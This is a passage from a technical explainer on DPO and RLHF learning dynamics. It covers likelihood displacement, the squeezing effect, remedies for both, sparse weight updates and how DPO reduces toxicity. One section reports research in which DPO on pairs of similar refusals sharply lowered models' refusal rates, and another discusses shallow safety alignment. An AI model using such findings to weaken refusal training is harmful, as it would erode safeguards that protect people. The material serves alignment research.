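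The preferred response can become more likely early in a run and less likely later. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, computed the bracketed terms while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO. The preferred response's term started positive and later turned negative, and its log-probability rose slowly before falling. This likely happens because DPO tends to lengthen g⁻ as it makes the rejected response less likely. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits gets longer as the token becomes less likely.

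These formulas cover one pair at a time. In a real batch, other pairs also change the weights, and Razin and colleagues show that those pairs can further lower the probability of y⁺ even when their responses have nothing in common with y⁺.

### An example with shared weights

In the earlier example, where each response had its own logit, the preferred response always became more likely. A real network computes all the logits at each position from one hidden state h, a vector that represents the text so far. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with h.

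In a vocabulary of three tokens, A is preferred, B is rejected and C appears in no pair. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to h is its output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all the output vectors. With the vectors in the table below, the average is (1.6, 0.2), so the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) for A and (0.4, −1.2) for B. The inner product of the two gradients is 0.40, and their squared lengths are 0.20 and 1.60. Since 0.40 lies between the squared lengths, the probabilities of both A and B should fall.

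The DPO step moves h along A − B = (0, 1). With β = 0.1, a margin of zero and a learning rate of 10, as in the earlier example, it moves by 0.5:

| Token | Output vector | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | (2, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B (rejected) | (2, −1) | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| C (other) | (0, 2) | 0.20 | +1.0 | 0.43 |

A and B have the same first coordinate, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the direction in which they differ. C's output vector points further in that direction than A's does. The odds of A against B improve from 3 to about 4.9, so the loss falls, but C gains the most.

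This example trains only the hidden state. If a small step also trained the output vectors, it would raise A's logit directly, and with these numbers A would become more likely. Whether displacement happens in a real network therefore depends on how far the hidden state moves compared with the output vectors.

### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Output vectors encode meaning, so tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with refusing or disagreeing. For every token pair that Razin and colleagues measured, the difference had a longer component at right angles to the preferred token's vector than along it.

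To test the consequences, they used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. After one pass of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one-token responses. They repeated this on up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens:

| Model | Preferred and rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
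| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability moved to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity or to interference between many examples and tokens. This experiment used only one prompt and one token, so such interference cannot be the cause.

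The figures give the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so they make the final models look worse than they were. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 that of a variant of "no" had risen by 0.90. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" was 0.84 higher at the end of the run than at the start. The models often favored the opposite answer only temporarily. However, developers usually show the model each pair only once or a few times, so a real run may well end while the model still favors the opposite answer.

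### Which pairs cause the fall

For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score has the same form as the condition for the preferred response's probability to fall, with hidden states in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass over the data. It is an approximation because the underlying theorem gives each pair of hidden states its own coefficient between −2 and 2, while the score uses 1 for every pair, since most coefficients turned out to be positive.

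The researchers tested this approximation by ranking the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES score and training models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher the subset's score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, in every model tested. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits between the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the fall.

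In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the preferred one. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each extra rejected token usually adds to the score. If the rejected response contained each of the preferred response's hidden states twice, H⁻ would equal 2H⁺ and the score would be ‖H⁺‖². A length-normalised version of the score corrects for this.

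Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took several hundred unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and sampled two responses to each from a model. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

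Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, about 18 out of 370, prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Training on pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, written by a range of models and labelled by humans, also caused no displacement. These results support the idea that the contrast within a pair matters more than the number of pairs.

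How much damage training does also depends on the training settings. Razin and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the largest that gave stable training. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues repeated the Gemma experiment with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a smaller batch. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%.

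### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another cause, which does not require the two responses to be similar. Their three-factor formula for the influence of a training step gets a second term in DPO:

Δ log π ≈ −αA(K⁺G⁺ − K⁻G⁻)

Each of the two responses now has its own G, which describes how training on that response changes the logits, and its own K, which describes how much that change affects the text whose probabilities we are tracking. The squeezing effect comes from the term with the minus sign.

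Consider one position where every token has its own logit. A step of size η that lowers log π(y⁻) reduces that token's logit by η(1 − π(y⁻)) and raises every other logit by η times that token's own probability. A token at 70% thus gets seventy times the rise of a token at 1%. With η = 1 and four tokens:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
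| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

D had only one percentage point to lose, so nearly all of A's ten-point gain comes from B and C. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the others. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected token is already unlikely and most of the probability is on one alternative, as is often the case in a pretrained model.

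In the earlier DPO example with independent logits, the upward push on the preferred response cancelled these side effects exactly, because both pushes acted on the same softmax. In a language model, this happens only at the first token where the two responses differ. After that, each response has its own prefix, so the later tokens of the rejected response get a downward push with no upward push in the same softmax. Through K⁻, this downward push can also affect the preferred response.

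Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many responses, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected ones. Almost all of these responses lost probability during DPO. The rephrased preferred responses fell more slowly than the rephrased rejected ones but faster than the original preferred responses, because training didn't directly push their probability up.

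To find where the probability had gone, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred responses had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90. The rise in the total shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, although the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a text that the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why some models start to repeat phrases after DPO.

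Their remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely, so when DPO pushes them down, it has more probability to remove and squeezes the other responses less. Before any DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

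By this account, responses sampled from the policy should cause less squeezing, because the policy already assigns them fairly high probability. But in the refusal experiments, both responses in each pair came from the model itself, and their similarity still caused displacement.

### How the downward push changes during training

A single downward push may move probability to the most likely response, but a full DPO run does not necessarily keep moving towards that response, because the upward push acts at the same time and both pushes change as the model does. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces endpoint probing, a method for separating the two pushes over a full run.

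They first finish training and record the final model's responses to held-out prompts. These responses are the endpoints. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and ask whether the next step would make the endpoints more likely. The loss on the endpoints is L_end, and the score for any part of the training loss is

δ = ⟨∇L_end, ∇L_part⟩

A positive score means a step on this part moves the model towards its final behaviour. Gradients add, so the upward and downward pushes have separate scores. In checks on DPO and PPO, the scores tracked the actual one-step changes almost perfectly.

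Wang and colleagues found that, in Pythia-2.8B, the upward push accounted for most of the model's movement to its endpoints on prompts like those in the training data. The downward push showed no clear contribution. On prompts from a different dataset with similar tasks, the upward push moved the model towards the endpoints early in training and the downward push moved it away, but later these effects swapped. The researchers found a similar transition in Qwen3-1.7B.

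A push away from the endpoints is not necessarily harmful, since the endpoints are just what the model ended up writing. Removing the downward push early lowered the win rate, and so did removing the upward push late. The researchers conclude that each push restrains the other at the stage when it opposes the movement. In PPO and GRPO, they did not see the pushes swap roles in this way. The downward push opposed the upward one throughout and roughly cancelled its movement towards the endpoints. This may help the policy keep exploring other responses.

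They used this result to design a DPO schedule that puts more weight on the upward push early and on the downward push late. This schedule improved win rates over ordinary DPO in the models they tested, including Llama-3-8B. If the late downward push did little except squeeze probability onto bad responses, strengthening it should have made the models worse. The finding counts against treating the downward push as a defect to minimise throughout training, though it does not contradict Ren and Sutherland's arithmetic for a single push.

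### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss. The first-order change in the preferred response becomes

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ α[(βσ(−m) + λ)‖g⁺‖² − βσ(−m)⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩]

A large enough λ makes this positive. In the shared-weight example with β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, any λ above 0.05 is enough. In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues tuned λ and used 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Adding the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more. The SFT term also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which helps only if those responses are good. Yuan and colleagues describe a variant called DPO-Positive, which adds its penalty only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability.

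Yuan and colleagues propose dividing the preferred and rejected gradients by their own lengths. The preferred response's change is then proportional to ‖g⁺‖ times one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is never negative. The rejected response also never becomes more likely. The drawback is that training must compute the two gradients separately. Jian and colleagues instead add a penalty when the rejected gradient is longer than the preferred one, and combine this with SFT in a two-level optimisation. They report better reasoning accuracy than with DPO.

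Gradient gating weakens the downward push only where it is likely to squeeze. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss by

g = σ(50(s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is almost fully open at s = 0.2, where g = 0.99, and almost closed at s = 0.02, where g = 0.02. It also slows the growth of the margin in the loss, so the upward push on the preferred response lasts longer. Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, measuring changes in log-probability from the SFT model:

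| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift (one schedule weakens all downward pushes) | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pulls implicit rewards to fixed targets) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

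Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not stop the probability of the preferred responses from falling here, although it reduced the damage to unrelated responses. The higher win rates they reported may therefore have come from preserving other good responses. IPO nearly eliminates the fall without any gate, probably because it stops pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart once the gap between them reaches a finite size.

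Gating made the preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The evidence that it improves what the model writes is weaker, since gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons on only 30 prompts. Gating also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' schedule. The gate weakens the push against rejected responses as they become unlikely, while the schedule strengthens that push late in training. Both groups report improvements over DPO, but neither compared the two methods on the same models and prompts, so it remains unclear which works better.

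Sharpness-aware training changes the optimiser instead of the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss is flat. Luo and colleagues argue that pushing down a response's probability makes errors in the logits grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and that a suitable correction slows this growth. They perturb only the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to training time, whereas perturbing all the weights nearly doubles it.

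In their runs on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the preferred responses gained probability and the most confident ones stopped growing. Pythia's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5% on dialogue and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summaries. Too large a perturbation made it worse than DPO on summaries. The method also combines well with filtering, as their repeat of the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT shows:

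| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on half the pairs, chosen by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Filtering removes pairs that are too similar, and the optimiser limits squeezing on the rest, which may be why combining them works better than using either alone.

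Another approach replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO comes. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from a weakness in that derivation. An objective that penalises changes only for responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss as one that penalises changes for all responses. A general penalty has the form

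Σ π_ref(y | x) f(t), where t = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. With the narrower penalty, the optimal policy can therefore give every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. To prevent this, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above.

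Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. In effect, it divides β by t for each response, so β doubles when a response's probability halves. The condition on f is necessary but not sufficient, and the probability of preferred responses still fell when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries, though by less than with DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

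After one pass, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons with the starting model and SquaredPO won 50.8%, a difference within the margin of error. SquaredPO was also no better than DPO on general chat benchmarks at that stage. After four passes, DPO's win rate had dropped to 34.7%, while SquaredPO's was 51.0%. SquaredPO's advantage is that it avoids this decline in long runs, but it barely improved on the starting model at any point. The researchers did not tune its settings, so it might do better with tuning.

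### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the log-probability of one particular text is weak evidence of what users will see. The model would almost never write a response with a log-probability of −120 word for word, and this is still true at −132. The model's behaviour depends on the total probability of good responses, including paraphrases and alternatives that aren't in the dataset. For example, shifting probability from "Yes" to "yes" doesn't meaningfully change its behaviour.

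DPO has improved many models' general instruction following despite displacement, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless there. Most such prompts have many good answers, so the lost probability can shift to other good answers. In Pipano and colleagues' summarization tests, for example, one pass of DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than SquaredPO did, but DPO's summaries did no worse in comparisons. Displacement is also far from universal. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests, DPO lowered the preferred responses of LLaMA-7B by only 0.06 on one dataset and raised them by 1.1 on the other.

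A fall in the preferred response's probability can be desirable when that response is only the less bad of two. If both came from a model in the middle of training, the ideal policy may write neither. A fall can defeat the purpose of training when the preferred response is a refusal, because the model usually answers requests it does not refuse, and the probability lost by one refusal can easily move to a harmful response. Yuan and colleagues note that a fall also defeats the purpose when the model is meant to reproduce the preferred responses, such as a stronger model's answers or human solutions to maths problems.

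## Which weights and which words change

Preference training can change a model's responses a great deal while changing each weight very little. With Adam, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ move a weight by only about 0.001, even if every step is in the same direction. The changes in probability come from the combined effect of a very large number of these small shifts.

### How many weights change

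Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten language models before and after training. Seven algorithms had produced these models, including PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and SimPO. The weights were in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and the researchers counted a weight as changed if its value differed by more than 10⁻⁵. By this test, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, so training had changed roughly 5% to 30% of them. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Some of the results:

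| Model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO on text unlike the policy's own | 7.7% |

The last row suggests that the number of weights that change depends more on the training text than on the loss. SFT on answers sampled from the model itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged, much like reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% of weights unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that training on text to which the policy already assigns high probability requires little change to the weights.

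The changed weights were spread almost evenly over the layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead reports that most updates in 7B models trained by reinforcement learning were in the intermediate layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix changes. The rank averaged over 99% of the maximum in the four models they list, so the changes were sparse but not confined to a few directions.

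Different runs tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data and the algorithm also differed, 59% of the weights that DPO had changed also changed under PRIME, an online reinforcement learning method, compared with 23% expected by chance.

They then repeated the DPO and PRIME runs with every weight outside this subnetwork frozen. The average test score rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME. The resulting models were also nearly the same as the fully trained ones, with 94.0% of weights within 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. These percentages overstate the similarity because the frozen weights match automatically. In PRIME, about 80% of the weights were frozen, so roughly half of the trained weights differed by more than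 10⁻⁵, though all were within 10⁻⁴.

### What rounding hides

Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its bfloat16 value changes, which takes about 80 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training software usually applies the updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can add up, and rounds that copy each time the model runs.

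In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and found that 99.5% of the 32-bit weights changed from one synchronisation to the next, but only 0.6% of their bfloat16 copies did. When the weights were rounded to a finer 16-bit format, 2.4% changed, and when they were rounded to 8 bits, 0.07% did. These figures cover single updates, so they are not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' totals for whole runs, but they show how strongly the number of changed weights depends on the number format. Miahi and Belilovsky also found that about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step.

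*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the most direct test. Repeating the training in 32-bit arithmetic produced models that performed identically, with no sparsity in their weight updates.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ because a weight can move to the next bfloat16 value and still count as unchanged. Near 0.001, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.000008 apart. Using a test equivalent to exact equality in bfloat16, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real, though the absolute numbers depend on the measurement. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

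Zhu and colleagues argue that the location of the changes is more informative than the count. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. When two runs were compared in one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either run were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding alone would cause some of this overlap, because in every run small weights are more likely to register a small update. But when Zhu and colleagues trained only the weights that contribute most to a matrix's dominant directions, they got the worst results, while training only small weights outside those directions closely reproduced full training.

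The number of weights that change also depends on the optimiser, because Adam moves even weights with tiny gradients. In a follow-up paper, *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Gradient descent matched Adam in reinforcement learning on maths and beat it on coding, while changing only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights. Adam changed 8% to 13% in their GRPO runs on Qwen3 models.

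The number and size of weight changes are not a good guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict how much of an earlier task a network would forget. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence from the starting model explained 96%.

### How small an update can suffice

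Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers use mainly to save memory, limits the update directly. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the product has rank 1, B and A together contain 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% of the 16.8 million in W. Adding BA can change every weight the layer uses, but it can shift the layer's output along only one direction.

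A 2025 report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that even rank-1 LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning. So learning doesn't require the near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. That rank may be a by-product, since a matrix of many small, unrelated changes almost always has full rank, even if most of them have no useful effect. Li's 3B check, in which LoRA did about as well as training all the weights, suggests that training with preference losses doesn't require near-full rank either.

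So little change may be enough because the feedback contains little information. *Do We Need Adam?* repeats the estimate that each episode of reinforcement learning supplies a roughly constant number of bits, however long the response, while SFT supplies information with every token. A preference label carries at most one bit, so 60,000 labels amount to less than 8 kilobytes. A model can learn more than this from DPO because DPO also trains on the text of the responses.

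Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a randomly chosen 1% of the individual weights in Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They tried 20 such subsets, which overlapped no more than expected by chance, and nearly all did at least as well as full training. Performance held up reasonably well down to 0.05% of the weights and collapsed somewhere below 0.01%. The few trainable weights had to move further, and the learning rate for the 1% subsets was 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate for full training.

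In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) instead chose the weights to which the probabilities of the model's own responses were most sensitive before training. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random subsets of the same size did substantially worse. This seems to conflict with Adewuyi and colleagues' results, though different models and learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies are evidence against the idea that learning has to happen in one special subnetwork. Both also used training tasks with checkable answers, so they don't establish how few weights DPO needs.

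### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how such small changes alter the output. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The network holds a running vector x for each token, and the feed-forward block in each layer adds to it the sum

Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

Each of the block's 4,096 neurons has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, which makes certain tokens more likely. The neuron's activation m_i is large when x points in the same direction as k_i and close to zero when x points well away from it.

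The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal vectors. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in the classifier's toxic direction, and found many that promote swear words and insults. They ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, and the toxic value vectors were still there.

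DPO had made these vectors less active. Changes in earlier layers shifted x by a fairly consistent offset, away from the directions that activate the toxic neurons. Suppose x · k_i is 1 for a toxic neuron, and changes in 1,000 earlier neurons each lower it by 0.002. The inner product falls to −1, and with GPT-2's activation function m_i falls from 0.84 to −0.16. The toxic value vector has not changed, but the block no longer adds it to x.

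Much of the offset came from nearly inactive neurons. In GPT-2, these neurons have slightly negative activations, and their value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the offset. Multiplying a negative activation by this shift gives a small contribution in the direction of the offset.

A fixed offset also makes sense mathematically. As in the earlier example with shared weights, DPO on two possible next tokens moves the hidden state along the difference between their output vectors. If many pairs push it in similar directions, the effect is roughly that of adding one vector to the hidden state. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this approximation, which is poor when the pairs involve very different tokens or when the right behaviour depends on the context.

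Later work confirmed that the changes are small and widely distributed, but did not find that lower activation of toxic neurons explains most of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the original models and changed only the toxic neurons, setting each one's activation to its average value after DPO. Doing this to the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

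In all four models, DPO slightly shifted the activations of neurons throughout the feed-forward blocks. Just over half the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, leaving a small net reduction. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Copying the changes in all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The four groups don't fully account for DPO's effect because they exclude the neurons that contributed more to the toxic direction.

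The effect may become visible only late in the network. In a toxicity test in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), the predictions of a DPO model differed from the base model's only in the last three layers, where the probability fell from 0.16 to 0.13. Small shifts in earlier layers could still cause this difference if they change the predicted token only once they add up.

### Why the first few words change most

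Within a response, the change is largest near the beginning. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts. The KL divergence between their next-token distributions was about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later. The aligned model had gone through SFT as well as preference training, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful ones.

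*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) named this pattern "shallow safety alignment". It also shows that making an unaligned model more likely to begin with a refusal can make it nearly as safe as an aligned model. If the probability of a refusal's first token rises from 0.05 to 0.9, every refusal that starts with that token becomes 18 times as likely, with no change to later predictions.

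The gradient helps explain why training stops there. The upward push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Once a response begins as a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so p is higher and the push is weaker. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε).

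They also measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both refusals and harmful responses, the average rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. An average p of 0.5 still leaves half of the maximum push, and with ε = 0.5 the bound guarantees nothing. The measurements therefore support a weaker gradient on later tokens, but not one close to zero.

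DPO's loss provides a further reason, because it gives a pair less weight as the margin grows. If changes to the opening tokens alone raise the margin to 2, updates to the later tokens get only about a quarter of their original weight. Another explanation, from Bach and colleagues, is that early tokens influence all later predictions, while the training signal for late tokens weakens over a long context.

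Both groups propose extra training for the later positions. Bach and colleagues penalise the tokens that the base model still favours in harmful contexts. They also train the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates what alignment changed, with logits equal to 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. They report that attacks on the model succeeded 48% to 98% less often and that it kept its general abilities. Lyu and colleagues train the model to switch to a refusal after a response has already turned harmful, which also made it more robust.

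### Reweighting or new ability

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as changing how often a model uses its existing abilities, without adding new ones, and cites work on reasoning by Yue and colleagues. In one sense this is true of all training, because a language model already gives every possible response some probability and training can only redistribute that probability.

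But redistribution can change probabilities enormously. If training raises the probability of each token in a 200-token solution from 0.5 to 0.8, the whole solution becomes about 10⁴¹ times as likely. A response the model would never have produced in practice can become typical. Calling this "reweighting" is misleading, because most people would call it a new ability. A more useful test is whether the original model would produce responses of the same quality in a realistic number of attempts.

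RLHF should stay fairly close to what the model can already do, because it reinforces only responses that the policy samples, and rare responses gain probability slowly. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under certain conditions, policy gradients lead to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Over many steps, though, the policy samples from new distributions and can reach responses that were once extremely rare. DPO's preferred responses don't have to be sampled from the policy and may come from a stronger model.

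Evidence from the weights does not settle whether preference training adds new abilities or only reweights those the base model already has. The GPT-2 study shows that an old behaviour can remain in the network after training suppresses it. This fits the argument in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that safety training makes harmful text less likely without removing the ability to write it. However, training could still add new abilities alongside the old ones. The success of rank-1 updates does not rule this out either, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the output. Reweighting is a reasonable description of training for tone, format or refusals, which a base model can already produce. It is less certain as a description of long reinforcement learning runs on hard problems.

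## Training on fresh samples or on a fixed dataset

RLHF trains on responses freshly sampled from the current policy, which are called on-policy data. DPO usually trains on pairs of responses that developers collected beforehand, and responses from another model or an earlier version of the policy are called off-policy. RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, so in principle they could produce the same model, but whether they do depends largely on which responses the data contain.

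### When RLHF and DPO share an optimum

The policy π* that maximises the RLHF objective also minimises the DPO loss if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent π*, and there are enough labels to reflect the true preference rates. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) restates this result. For π* to be the only solution, the pairs must also cover the responses the model might give. Kim and colleagues describe what can happen if they don't. We can take any policy that minimises the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor, and distribute the remaining probability among other responses however we like. The loss stays the same because it depends only on ratios within pairs.

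Suppose the reference model gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset compares only A and B, and 75% of labels favour A. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. For RLHF, suppose a reward model scores A at 1.10 and both B and C at 0:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
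| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.44 |
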